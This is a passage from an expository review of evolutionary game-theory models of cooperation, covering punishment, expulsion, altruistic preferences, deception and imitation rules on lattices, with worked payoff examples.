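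The all-defector state is also stable for all parameter values, and no equilibrium contains all three types. The model therefore suggests how cooperation could collapse in a real commons. A higher resource price or better harvesting technology raises the gain from overharvesting, and contact with the outside world can make local sanctions hurt less. Such changes gradually raise the share of enforcers needed to sustain cooperation, with no visible effect until it exceeds the actual share. Cooperation then collapses suddenly, and reversing the original change does not restore it.

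Unconditional cooperators are safe in such a village only while defectors rarely arrive, because each arrival slightly reduces the enforcers' share. Sethi and Somanathan note that if newcomers are always defectors, the enforcers eventually become too few. They also note that a small, steady inflow of all three types can keep cooperation stable for some parameter values. Migration between groups can provide this inflow.

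### Twenty groups with migration

Bowles and Gintis simulated 20 groups that started with 20 selfish agents each. Offspring have a 1% chance of being a different type from their parent. Each period, 5% of group members want to move. Each group admits newcomers equal to 3% of its membership, drawn from those who want to move and from agents living alone. A group that falls below six members disbands, and members of the largest groups resettle its site. Random deaths keep the total population constant.

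Cooperation can appear within 500 periods, or 125 generations, and all three types then persist. The table gives averages over the last 1,000 periods of 25 runs. The runs lasted 30,000 periods according to the article's text and 50,000 according to its table of results.

| | Punishers | Altruists | Selfish agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 37.2% | 24.6% | 38.2% |
| Share of the type living alone | 0.38% | 0.48% | 10% |
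| Presence in disbanding groups, relative to punishers | 1 | 1.21 | 3.4 |

The shirking rate for the whole population is 11.1%, so selfish agents shirk a little under a third of the time. Results varied very little between runs, with standard errors below 1.14 percentage points.

Mutation alone cannot explain why a quarter of the population are altruists. Among selfish agents, an altruist loses about 0.1 per period, and at most 0.5% of agents per period can turn into altruists, so mutation and selection would balance with altruists at 5% of the population or less. It is less clear whether the altruists' share would stay as high with much less mutation, because Bowles and Gintis varied the mutation rate but plotted how long cooperation took to appear, not how many altruists were left.

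### Gains within groups, losses between them

The altruists' share stays roughly constant because two effects cancel out. The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970, separates them:

W̄Δx̄ = Σ qᵢ(Wᵢ − W̄)xᵢ + Σ qᵢxᵢ(Aᵢ − Wᵢ)

Here x̄ is the altruists' share of the whole population and Δx̄ is its change in one period. Group i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, and altruists make up a share xᵢ of the group. Fitness is 1 plus the payoff, so Aᵢ is the fitness of the group's altruists, Wᵢ the average fitness of its members, and W̄ the average for the population. The second sum corrects a misprint in the article. The first sum is negative if altruists are concentrated in groups that grow slowly, and the second is positive if altruists multiply faster than the other members of their own groups.

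In an example with two groups of 20, one has 14 punishers, five altruists and one selfish agent, so nobody shirks and everyone earns 0.1. The other is the second group in the payoff table, where altruists earn 0.061 and the average member earns 0.044. Altruists gain 0.0041 within groups. They lose 0.0035 between groups, because they make up half of the lower-earning group but only a quarter of the higher-earning one, so the two effects nearly cancel.

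In a 5,000-period stretch of a simulation, Bowles and Gintis found the same signs, a gain within groups and a loss between them. The sum varied widely from one measurement to the next. Its average had to be close to zero because the equation is an accounting identity and the altruists' share was nearly steady. The signs are more informative than the sum because they show that altruists benefit from the punishers in their own groups and that groups with many altruists do worse as a result.

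For example, settlers refounded one group in period 320 with similar numbers of each type. Punishers soon drove out the selfish agents, and altruists took their place. From period 330 altruists also displaced the punishers, and by about period 340 the group consisted of many altruists and a few selfish agents. Over the next ten periods the selfish agents multiplied at the altruists' expense, and the group then shrank. Some punishers migrated in near the end and shirking fell, but so many members had been shirking that expelling them made the group smaller still. It disbanded in period 390.

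The altruists' rise in that group was probably due more to chance births, deaths and moves than to selection, because the group had only 20 individuals and random deaths usually remove 5% to 8% of the population per period. Even with the six selfish agents of the second group in the payoff table, altruists outgrow punishers by about 2% per period, or about a fifth over ten periods. Chance also explains how cooperation starts. Sooner or later, some group happens to get enough punishers, grows, and sends out migrants and settlers.

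### Group size, kinship and competition between groups

Punishers are less likely to reach the share they need by chance in a large group. With no altruists present and s at 0.3, they out-earn selfish agents only once they make up just over a fifth of the group, which takes five members in a group of 20 and 26 in a group of 120. In Bowles and Gintis's simulations, punishers rarely invaded a selfish population when groups averaged more than about 120 members.

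Cooperation has more chances to emerge when there are more groups. With 50 groups, cooperation became high after about 1,500 periods even at a mutation rate of 0.2%. With 20 groups and any lower rate, shirking first fell below 10% after about 30,000 periods.

Offspring normally stay in their parent's group, so some groupmates are relatives. The model has no sexual reproduction, so two agents are related if they belong to the same clone. A member shares a clone with about 10% of its group, ranging from 7% to 14% within a run. Punishers therefore partly protect their own kin, and altruists who let the group decline partly harm theirs. When Bowles and Gintis scattered all offspring at random among the groups, cooperation persisted, but the punishers' share fell from 37% to 22% and shirking rose from 11% to 24%. With half of the offspring scattered, shirking was about 18%.

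Many other models rely on the extinction of whole groups. Bowles and Gintis mention one they published in 2003 with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, in which punishment can evolve because groups that uphold their norms are more likely to survive. In the expulsion model, the members of a failed group survive, and the long-run shares hardly change if groups disband only when a single member is left. Successful groups still replace unsuccessful ones by growing faster and sending out migrants. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* counts migration and the imitation of prestigious groups as forms of competition between groups, alongside war and extinction.

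Researchers disagree about whether punishment needs competition between groups. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* that modest punishment can elicit a good deal of cooperation without it. *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* combines competition between groups with the freedom to opt out, and distinguishes punishers who fine defectors from those who exclude them from the shared benefit. By that distinction, the punishers in Bowles and Gintis's model are excluders.

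Some experimental evidence links punishment of defectors to group competition. In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012), people played prisoner's dilemmas in groups and punished defectors more when their group was competing with another one, while punishment of cooperators did not change. Past selection between groups could explain this result, but so could people simply wanting their side to win.

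### The dispute over costly punishment

In laboratory experiments, many people pay to punish free riders, even when they will never meet them again. The philosopher Francesco Guala (2012) accepts this in *Reciprocity*, but he thinks the evidence shows only that the experiments measure a motive to punish, not that they reproduce the process that sustains cooperation in everyday life.

His main argument comes from anthropology. The Mbuti of central Congo hunt by driving animals into a line of nets. Colin Turnbull, who lived with them, described how a hunter called Cephu secretly set up his net in front of the others and caught the first animal. The camp mocked him, one of the headmen calmly invited him to leave, and people searched his family's huts and took all the meat. Later someone brought him food. This was punishment, but a whole camp carried it out against one small family that could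 not fight back, and nobody wasted the meat. Among the Hadza of East Africa, people usually respond to a lazy or stingy neighbour by moving away, which is closer to partner choice than to expulsion.

Guala adds that laboratory rules usually protect punishers from revenge. In the few experiments that allowed it, players avenged about a quarter of all punishments, and punishment no longer increased cooperation. Lasting institutions tend to ensure that punishers lose little or even profit. For example, villages in the Italian region of Trentino had written charters for their common pastures from the 13th century until Napoleon abolished the charters. Guards fined people who broke the rules and kept a third of each fine.

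In the expulsion model, expelling one shirker reduces a punisher's payoff by 0.1, as much as a full period's work does. If Guala is right that individuals lose next to nothing by ostracising someone, k is close to zero. Altruists would then gain almost nothing by leaving the punishing to others. They would earn almost the same as punishers in every group and could displace them only by drift.

Bowles, Robert Boyd, Sarah Mathew and Peter Richerson replied in the same journal. They call punishment costly whenever the punisher loses more than they gain by it, because even a small net loss tempts people to leave punishing to others. They agree that the kinds that involve larger losses are usually collective. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, had already modelled collective punishment. In the model, punishers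 first signal that they are willing to punish, and go ahead only if enough others have signalled too. If players meet at random, the population ends up either with neither punishment nor cooperation, or with a lasting mix of punishers and non-punishers in which most people cooperate.

They also cite cases in which punishment was dangerous. Among the Aranda of central Australia, elders sometimes chose young men to execute a wrongdoer. In two recorded cases, the dead man's relatives thought the execution unjust and killed the young men. Among the Turkana, African herders with no central authority, men of a coward's own age group beat him for his cowardice in battle, even though they were not the victims.

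These examples concern war, killing and sacrilege more than shirking. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm coded 50 foraging societies for the same debate and found reports of capital punishment in 24 of them. Eleven societies in his table executed people for malicious sorcery, but only one did so for theft and one for cheating over meat. Polly Wiessner judged that six of 124 cases of sanctioning among the !Kung of the Kalahari were costly. Three were about land, two about sex and one about removing an old leader, and in all six more than five people shared the cost.

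Herbert Gintis and Ernst Fehr answered that effective punishment is bound to be rare. They point out that the average American taxpayer never pays a penalty for tax evasion, yet nobody doubts that the threat matters. Their argument fits the expulsion model well, because nobody shirks and nobody has to leave when punishers exceed 63%. It explains why anthropologists see little punishment, but not why the punishment they do see places so little burden on the punishers.

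Henrich and Chudek, who are on the same side as Bowles and Gintis, reject Guala's claim that their research programme rests on uncoordinated costly punishment, and they list models that rely on reputation or signalling instead. But they also report that in experiments in small-scale societies around the world, communities of fewer than about 50 people used little or no costly punishment. They agree that models relying on it do not match how such societies maintain their norms. This evidence is awkward for the expulsion model, whose baseline groups have 20 members.

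Guala closed the debate by granting that the urge to punish is real and may help to create institutions that punish at low cost, but he still objected that nobody had rigorously measured the costs and benefits of punishment in the field. Later work has added cases without settling this. *Norm violations and punishments across human societies* describes a study of 444 transgressions among Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia, which found no evidence that third parties punished. Third parties mediated, and the demands for a penalty came mostly from victims. This counts less against Bowles and Gintis than it may seem, because a shirker in their model lowers everyone's share of the output, so every groupmate is a victim. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* finds good evidence for a motive to punish, but heads its discussion "Costly punishment is rare and old".

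### Conditional cooperators who punish

The expulsion model conflicts with experimental results in a second way. If its agents filled in a contribution table for a game without punishment, about 62% would give the same high amount whatever others gave, and the selfish 38% would give nothing. In experiments, few players give a high amount unconditionally, and the most common type is the conditional cooperator, which the model does not include.

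*Evolution of altruistic punishments among heterogeneous conditional cooperators* (Battu, 2021) adds punishment to a population of conditional cooperators like the one in the 2018 model of Battu, Pammi and Srinivasan, where agents donate once enough others have. The threshold for donating ranges from 0, which in effect makes an agent an unconditional cooperator, to 100, which makes it a free rider. Each donation of 1 is tripled and divided among all 100 agents, so both dilemma ratios are about 0.49. After three rounds, agents meet in random pairs and tend to punish a partner whose threshold is higher than their own. The punished agent loses three times what the punisher loses. Agents then copy others who earned more.

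Thresholds fell a long way when punishment was severe and frequent.

| Loss per punishment | Average threshold, punishment after every generation | Average threshold, punishment half as often |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 14.4 |
| 0.9 | 17.0 | 31.8 |

With an average threshold of 8.5, most agents donate once a few others do. In a cooperative population they would be hard to tell from altruists, although they would stop donating if cooperation collapsed. The population stayed mixed in every case, but Battu also had agents make errors 10% of the time when copying another agent's threshold, usually by several points. This much mutation produces variety regardless of selection, including some agents with a threshold of exactly 0.

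In Battu's model, a single number determines both how readily an agent donates and how readily it punishes. Battu justifies this by citing experiments and field studies in which the people most willing to contribute are also the most willing to punish. Field research on 49 groups of Ethiopian herders who managed forests together is consistent with this. Groups with more conditional cooperators planted more trees, and Henrich and Chudek add that conditional cooperation also predicted how well groups monitored their forests. But the assumption rules out agents who always donate and never punish. In the expulsion model, altruists increase relative to punishers by behaving this way. If the two traits could vary separately in Battu's model, such agents would also avoid the loss of payoff from punishing.

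## Altruistic preferences that others can recognise

Battu's agents inherit a threshold for donating, and most of the other agents discussed so far inherit a complete rule of behaviour. People might instead inherit something less specific, such as how much they care about others, and work out their moves from that. Alger (2022) recounts in *Evolutionarily stable preferences* that economists took preferences as given for decades. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari changed this in 1992 with what is now called the indirect evolutionary approach. In the short run, players keep their preferences and choose whatever satisfies them best. In the long run, the preferences that spread are those whose owners earn the most material payoff, regardless of satisfaction, so a player who is happy to be exploited still leaves fewer offspring.

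According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), an altruistic preference affects its owner's payoff in two ways. It lowers the payoff directly, because the altruist passes up moves with higher payoffs for itself. It also has an indirect effect, because partners who know what the altruist wants change their own behaviour in response. This indirect effect can raise the altruist's payoff by more than the direct loss.

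Which effect is larger depends on the game. Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, found that it matters whether the players' choices are strategic complements, where more effort from one makes the other want to do more, or strategic substitutes, where it makes the other want to do less. Suppose two players choose efforts x and y, and the first earns x(1 + ky − x) while the second earns the same with x and y swapped. Efforts are complements if k is positive and substitutes if it is negative. At k = 0.5, two selfish players earn 0.444 each. A player who gives the partner's payoff a weight of 1/3 works harder, and a selfish partner who knows this works harder too. The altruist then earns 0.446, which is less than the partner's 0.465 but more than selfish players earn with one another, so altruists can spread when rare. Two altruists earn 0.469 each, which is more than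 a selfish newcomer would earn with one of them. At k = −0.5, each player's effort lowers the other's payoff, so the altruist works less. The selfish partner responds by working more, and the altruist earns 0.157, compared with 0.160 for each player in a selfish pair.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players can only cooperate or defect, and a slight change in their preferences usually doesn't change what they choose. But the distinction between complements and substitutes determines the result there too.

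### Two thresholds and four types

Mohammad Salahshour and Iain Couzin apply the approach to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*. Each player inherits an altruism weight α between 0 and 1 and tries to maximise

(1 − α) × own payoff + α × partner's payoff

The players know each other's weights. They play a Nash equilibrium of the game as they see it, a pair of moves from which neither would want to switch alone.

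Against a cooperator, cooperating gives both players R, so the player values it at R. Defecting gives the player T and the partner S, which the player values at (1 − α)T + αS. Cooperating is better if

α > α_C = (T − R)/(T − S)

Against a defector, cooperating is worth (1 − α)S + αT to the player, and defecting is worth P. Cooperating is better if

α > α_D = (P − S)/(T − S)

(The article prints this second inequality in reverse, but its list of types uses the correct direction.) The two thresholds divide players into four types.

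| Type | Altruism weight | Reply to a cooperator | Reply to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | Below both thresholds | D | D |
| Conditional cooperator | Above α_C, below α_D | C | D |
| Conditional defector | Above α_D, below α_C | D | C |
| Altruist | Above both thresholds | C | C |

Conditional cooperators and conditional defectors cannot both exist in the same game, since one needs α_C to be the lower threshold and the other needs α_D to be. With τ for the temptation ratio and ρ for the risk ratio, the thresholds are

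α_C = τ/(1 + τ + ρ) and α_D = ρ/(1 + τ + ρ)

Conditional cooperators therefore need a temptation ratio below the risk ratio, which means that T − R must be less than P − S. A player then gives up less by cooperating when the partner also cooperates, so this condition is the prisoner's dilemma's version of strategic complements.

| Game | τ | ρ | α_C | α_D | Type between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
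| T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1, S = 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Conditional cooperator |
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Conditional defector |
| Prison sentences | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Conditional cooperator |
| Donation game, b = 3, c = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| Lattice experiment | 0.43 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | Conditional defector |

At R = 3, defectors take over. They earn 5 from both altruists and conditional defectors. Conditional defectors also earn 5 from altruists but nothing from defectors, and altruists do even worse. Both of these types cooperate with defectors, so altruism brings no reward.

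Salahshour and Couzin varied R while keeping T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, and cooperation evolved only when R was above 4, where the temptation and risk ratios are both 1/3. In another series they kept R = 3 and raised T, and cooperators lost their dominance at T = 4, where both ratios are 1/2. The ratios had different values at the two limits, but they were equal to each other in both cases. This mechanism therefore fails when temptation is strong relative to risk. It also fails in every donation game, however large the benefit, because the two ratios are always equal there.

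This serious restriction also makes the theory easy to test against experiments. In Eichenseer and Moser's prisoner's dilemma, both thresholds are 1/3, so second movers should reply to both moves in the same way, whatever their altruism weight. Yet 134 of the 232 participants were conditional cooperators. On the lattice, cooperating with a defector cost nothing and gave the neighbour 10 cents, so anyone with even a slight concern for others should have cooperated. Most volunteers defected instead. A fixed weight on other people's payoffs cannot explain the conditional cooperation in these experiments, so either people's concern for others must depend on how the others behave, or something other than altruism must be causing it.

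### Cycles when the thresholds leave room

At R = 4.5, a conditional cooperator that appears in a selfish population is at no disadvantage. It defects on selfish partners and earns 1, as they do, and it can earn more with other conditional cooperators. Biologists and economists call this the secret handshake. It allows cooperation to be advantageous while it is still rare, which many other models don't explain. All of the simulations started with α = 0 for everyone.

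When two conditional cooperators meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Salahshour and Couzin assume that the players choose at random, with probabilities that leave each partner indifferent between C and D. A conditional cooperator with weight α then receives cooperation from another one with probability

(α_D − α)/(α_D − α_C)

This is 50% at α = 0.15. Oddly, the more altruistic of two conditional cooperators receives less cooperation. This is because the partner's probabilities of cooperating depend on what would make the player indifferent, and a more altruistic player needs less cooperation to be indifferent.

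With all conditional cooperators at α = 0.15, the average payoffs are:

| | Against an altruist | Against a defector | Against a conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| **Defector** | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 4.5 | 1 | 2.625 |

Altruists earn more than conditional cooperators when defectors are absent, because everyone cooperates with an altruist. The three types then replace one another in the same order as altruists, defectors and tit-for-tat players do in repeated games. Here, however, conditional cooperators are at a disadvantage because they fail to coordinate, not because they make mistakes or have to monitor others.

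Under the replicator equation, the three types earn the same payoff when the population is 53% altruists, 31% defectors and 16% conditional cooperators. The ratios of altruists and defectors to conditional cooperators follow the equations ecologists use for prey and predators, and the population shares circle this point in closed loops instead of settling there. Altruists average 53% of the population over each loop.

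That average is sensitive to how well conditional cooperators get on with one another.

| Weight of conditional cooperators | How often they cooperate with each other | Altruists | Defectors | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 80% | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| 0.15 | 50% | 53% | 31% | 16% |
| 0.18 | 20% | 24% | 56% | 20% |

Selection among conditional cooperators favours the lower weights, which attract more cooperation, and so indirectly helps the altruists. The outcome also depends on the reproduction rule. In the main version of the model, the number of offspring rises exponentially with payoff, which is more favourable to defectors. At α = 0.15, the equilibrium under this rule has only 21% altruists and about two-thirds defectors.

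Altruists are rarer in stronger dilemmas, even where conditional cooperators can exist. For instance, with T = 10, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 0, the temptation ratio is 4 and the risk ratio is 5. Conditional cooperators midway between the thresholds make up 82% of the population at the balance point, and altruists only 5%.

### Lattices, population size and mutation

The simulations had 10,000 agents and a mutation rate of 0.001, with each mutant drawing a new α at random between 0 and 1. At R = 4.5, 80% of mutants are altruists, but mutation alone would keep altruists at only about 0.2% of a population of defectors, so selection must account for nearly all of the altruists in the cycles. Mutation matters more at the start. At R = 4.1, the thresholds are 0.18 and 0.2, so only one mutant in 50 is a conditional cooperator, and a population of 10,000 gets one about every five generations.

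With fewer agents or less mutation, one type can take over by chance, and the population then alternates between long periods of high and low altruism, as one would expect of closed loops, which have no pull towards the middle. Salahshour and Couzin report similar results with other ways of introducing mutants and other assumptions about which equilibrium players choose. If conditional cooperators always chose mutual cooperation, they would earn exactly as much as altruists when there were no defectors, and the proportions of the two types would drift.

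On a square lattice where agents play only their four nearest neighbours, the cycles are weaker and there are fewer defectors. Otherwise little changes, and the replicator equation for a well-mixed population predicts the results closely. Clusters of cooperators usually matter much more on lattices because they protect their members from defectors. Here, players already know each other's preferences, so they need this protection less.

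### How well players must see one another

The results so far depend on players knowing one another's weights. Salahshour and Couzin think this is reasonable for small groups, or where people have reputations. If preferences are completely hidden and players meet at random, partners cannot treat altruists any better than defectors. Only the direct effect of altruism then remains, and selection favours selfishness.

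Economists have proposed several ways in which people might recognise each other's preferences. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, suggests that emotions reveal them. A blush can expose a lie, but being known as someone who blushes is an advantage in situations that require trust. His honest and dishonest types differ in such signs, but telling them apart takes effort.

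The cost of that effort can keep both types in the population. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose checking partners lowers an honest player's payoff by 0.3 but lets them deal only with other honest players. Honest players who check then earn 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. If a share h of the population is honest, those who skip the check earn 2h − (1 − h) = 3h − 1. Checking earns more as long as h is below 90%, and dishonest players can then play only with one another and earn nothing. Above 90%, honest players stop checking and dishonest ones exploit them, so the population settles near 90% honest.

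In any donation game, the dishonest share is the cost of checking divided by b. Checking is worthwhile only if it costs less than b − c, so with a checking cost of 0.3 and c = 1, honesty can survive dilemma ratios up to 3.3. Unlike the altruism weight, this mechanism works in donation games, and it produces a stable mix instead of cycles. But honest players who check select their partners, so they resemble the cooperators who refuse defectors in models of partner choice more than they resemble players who cooperate whatever others do.

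Recognition need not be very accurate to make defection unprofitable. If conditional cooperators spot a defector with probability p and otherwise cooperate, a lone defector among them earns pP + (1 − p)T. This is less than R when

p > τ/(1 + τ)

The required accuracy is 12.5% in the game with R = 4.5, and 50% if the temptation ratio is 1.

A much harder test is whether any cooperative population can resist every possible mutant. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that if players always or nearly always observe each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes, meaning those with the highest total payoff, can be stable. This rules out mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma, because mutants could use the secret handshake, but it doesn't guarantee that mutual cooperation is stable. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, used the same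 kind of partial observation, in which each player sees the partner's type with some probability and otherwise learns nothing. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, they found no stable population unless that probability is 100%.

The reason is probably the mutants who cheat only occasionally. To deter them, players must be ready to defect if there is even a slight chance that their partner will. Players this sensitive would also stop cooperating with partners whose preferences they cannot read once the population contains a few cheats. The absence of a stable population doesn't mean that cooperation disappears, however. The cycles at R = 4.5 would also fail the test for stability, although altruists keep returning in them.

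### Hidden preferences and non-random partners

In Alger and Weibull's (2013) model, preferences are private, but players are more likely than chance to meet others of their own type, for example because they interact with relatives. A player of a rare type meets another of that type with probability σ, which Alger and Weibull call the index of assortativity.

They find that selection favours a preference they name *Homo moralis*. A player with this preference gives weight 1 − κ to its own payoff and weight κ to the payoff it would earn if its partner made the same move. The second term reflects the moral question "what if everyone did this?" rather than concern for the partner. The evolutionarily stable κ equals σ.

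In the prisoner's dilemma, this player cooperates with a cooperator if R is more than (1 − κ)T + κP, and with a defector if (1 − κ)S + κR is more than P. The two conditions are

- with a cooperator: κ > τ/(1 + τ)
- with a defector: κ > ρ/(1 + ρ)

In a donation game, both thresholds equal c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, players cooperate unconditionally if more than a third of a rare type's encounters are with its own kind, and otherwise defect. Dilemma ratios of 4.5 would raise the threshold to 82%. Full siblings, whose assortativity is one half, would cooperate only at ratios of at most 1.

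This gives a clear reason for unconditional cooperation without requiring recognition, but it doesn't explain why unconditional cooperators would be a minority among other types, because players with the stable κ all have the same preferences. It also does little to explain cooperation between strangers in a laboratory, unless they bring habits from encounters with family and friends.

In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), preferences affect both how people play and whom they pair up with. Selfish players can do badly in this model because they may get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium with one another. But players who want the most efficient outcome can also fail, even when they can choose like-minded partners.

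### Mimics and deceivers

A defector who could pass for an altruist would collect the benefits of altruism without bearing the loss. Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, whom Heller and Mohlin quote, warn that "we cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible", because it is common among animals and people. Robson and Samuelson want models in which the signs of a preference evolve along with the preference.

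In Heller and Mohlin's model, players inherit both preferences and a level of cleverness. A cleverer player is more likely to fool a less clever one about what it is going to do, but cleverness lowers its fitness. When deception fails, each player sees the other's preferences correctly.

Take a population in which everyone is naive and cooperates. A mutant pays k for its cleverness and fools its partner with probability q. When it succeeds, it earns T instead of R, and when it fails, it cooperates like everyone else. Its average payoff is R + q(T − R) − k, so deception doesn't pay as long as

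T − R ≤ k/q

Heller and Mohlin call the smallest value of the right-hand side across all levels of cleverness the effective cost of deception. They prove that mutual cooperation is stable exactly when this condition holds, and that otherwise the prisoner's dilemma has no stable population.

In a donation game with c = 1, cleverness that costs 0.3 and works 20% of the time has an effective cost of 1.5, which is enough to protect cooperation. If it works half the time, the effective cost is 0.6 and cooperation is no longer safe. A larger benefit b would make the dilemma weaker by the usual ratios, but it would not help because the gain from defecting on a cooperator would still be c.

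Heller and Mohlin conjecture that if the ability to deceive carries too small a fitness penalty, the population cycles between a state in which nearly everyone is naive and cooperates and a state in which players differ in cleverness and cooperate less. They leave the dynamics to later research.

A deceiver in this model reads its victim's preferences perfectly and can make the victim believe anything about what it will do next. Real con artists are less capable, which should make cooperation easier to protect. But the proof also assumes perfect observation whenever deception fails, and the earlier result shows how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

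Even where cooperation is stable, the players who keep mutants out in the proof cooperate only with partners they expect to cooperate and punish everyone else, so the stable population doesn't consist of altruists. Altruists could drift in among these players, as they do among tit-for-tat players, and eventually let in defectors, who wouldn't need to deceive anyone.

### Competition among cooperators

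In the 2025 model, conditional cooperators always cooperate with altruists. A more calculating player could notice that altruists cooperate regardless, defect on them, and cooperate only with partners who would otherwise retaliate. At R = 4.5, this player earns 5 from an altruist instead of 4.5, and still earns 4.5 from its own kind. The altruist earns nothing from it. In a population of only these two types, altruists earn less than the calculating players, whatever the proportions.

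No fixed altruism weight produces this behaviour, because a player with α low enough to defect on an altruist would also defect on everyone else. The behaviour is possible if a player's concern for others depends on what they are like, as laboratory evidence suggests it does. The economist David Levine argued that people in bargaining and public goods experiments respond to how altruistic they think their opponents are. Sethi and Somanathan showed that many kinds of reciprocal preference can survive selection, though they suspected that fewer would survive if reciprocators had to compete with one another.

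In *Competition among cooperators*, Danielson (2002) tested this suspicion with simulated agents in a variety of games. He confirmed that the best possible cooperation requires reciprocity, but found that reciprocity alone is not enough. Demanding reciprocators could displace more tolerant cooperators. In some simulations, agents raced for what he calls the "moral high ground". In others, preferences cycled unstably, or hierarchies formed in which some cooperators exploited others.

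The demanding reciprocators are a problem for altruists even in a population without defectors. A mechanism can keep defectors out and cooperation high but still eliminate unconditional cooperators, because other cooperators have learned that they can take advantage of them.

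## Different rules for copying others

The models just described, like nearly all the earlier ones, assume that payoffs determine which preferences spread, and that they do so in the same way for every agent. Among people, however, types spread by learning, and people may learn by different rules. For example, one person may copy whoever is doing best, while another changes behaviour only when dissatisfied.

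Members of a mixed population can therefore differ in how they play, as altruists and defectors do, or in the rules they use to change their play. Suppose two neighbours both cooperate, but one copies the highest earner nearby and the other ignores earnings. A successful defector next door can turn only the first into a defector.

In most of the models below, an agent either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them until its update rule changes its strategy, so its cooperation is unconditional between changes.

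### Six update rules

Suppose T = 1.25, R = 1 and P = S = 0, a weak dilemma with a temptation ratio of 0.25. A cooperator plays four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, so it earns 3. Each of those three cooperators earns 4. The fourth neighbour defects against three cooperators and earns 3.75. The table shows how likely the first cooperator is to switch to defection under six common copying rules.

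| Rule | Step | Chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | Copy the neighbour with the highest payoff, if it exceeds your own | 0 |
| Pairwise imitation | Pick a random neighbour and copy it with probability 1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − neighbour's payoff)/K]) | 20% if K = 0.5 |
| Replicator rule | Pick a random neighbour and, if it earned more, copy it with probability (payoff difference)/(4T) | 4% |
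| Moran rule | Copy a neighbour, picking each with a probability proportional to its payoff | 24% |
| Myopic best response | Switch if the other move would have earned more against the same neighbours | 100% |
| Aspiration | Switch with probability 1/(1 + exp[β(own payoff − aspiration)]) | Almost 0 if the aspiration is 2 and β = 10 |

K measures noise. When K is small, agents nearly always copy a neighbour who earned more, and when it is large, they copy almost at random. Under the last two rules, agents ignore what others earn and can take up a behaviour that nobody around them uses. The first four rules can only spread behaviour that already exists.

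### Clusters on a lattice

In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May placed cooperators and defectors on a square lattice and had them all imitate the best. Cooperators survived by forming clusters.

A straight border between a block of cooperators and a block of defectors shows how this works. If everyone has four neighbours, a cooperator on the border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3R + S. The defector opposite has only one and earns T + 3P. The defector therefore copies the cooperator when

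temptation ratio + risk ratio < 2

Cooperation can thus advance along straight borders even in a fairly strong dilemma. A lone defector inside a cluster is harder to contain. It earns 4T, more than anyone nearby, so its four neighbours copy it and form a plus sign of five defectors. Each outer defector then has three cooperators to exploit and earns 3T + P, while cooperators a little further away earn 4R. The patch stops growing if the temptation ratio is below 1/3, whatever the risk ratio, and otherwise keeps spreading. *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (Moyano and Sánchez, 2008) found that cooperation under this rule changes abruptly at temptation ratios of 1/3 and 1/2.

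Nowak and May's agents had eight neighbours and also played against themselves. *Hamming distance as a measure of spatial chaos in evolutionary games* (2023) maps the patterns this version produces at T between 1.8 and 2, a temptation ratio of 0.8 to 1. In this range cooperators and defectors coexist, in some cases in patterns that never stabilise.

With the replicator rule on the four-neighbour lattice, cooperators die out at every temptation above zero. The cooperator in the table, at the edge of a plus-shaped patch of defectors, shows why. Under imitate-the-best, it keeps cooperating because its cooperating neighbours earn more than the defector next to it. Under the replicator rule, it compares itself with one neighbour at a time, so it sometimes sees only the defector and may switch. The outer defectors have no neighbour who earns more than they do, so none of them switches back. The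 patch can therefore only grow, even at a temptation ratio where imitate-the-best would contain it.

Clusters of altruists are also vulnerable to less generous cooperators. In *Naïve imitation and partial cooperation in a local public goods model* (Herings, Peeters and colleagues, 2021), agents can cooperate fully, partly or not at all, and they copy whichever behaviour has the highest average payoff nearby. Partial cooperators limit the spread of altruists, while large initial groups of altruists help partial cooperators to spread. Partial cooperators never coexist stably with either altruists or defectors.

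### When rules compete

If cooperators' survival depends on the update rule, it matters which rules would survive. Several studies let agents copy a neighbour's rule as well as its behaviour. The next four studies all use a weak dilemma with T = b, R = 1 and P = S = 0, so the temptation ratio is b − 1 and the risk ratio is zero.

Szabó, Szolnoki and Vukov (2009), in *Selection of dynamical rules in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma games*, had every agent use pairwise imitation but varied K across agents, using up to 200 values between 0.001 and 2. An agent that compares itself with a neighbour makes two separate draws with the same probability, one for copying the neighbour's behaviour and one for copying its K. On a large square lattice, a single K takes over if some of the initial values allow cooperators and defectors to coexist, and the two behaviours continue to coexist afterwards. The winning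 K is close, but not identical, to the one that produces the most cooperation. If none of the initial values allows coexistence, defectors take over, everyone earns zero, and the values of K drift at random.

The shape of the network also affects which K wins. On a kagome lattice, a network of overlapping triangles, the lowest available K wins once the temptation ratio exceeds 0.18. Cooperators can survive there at ratios up to 0.5 with almost no noise.

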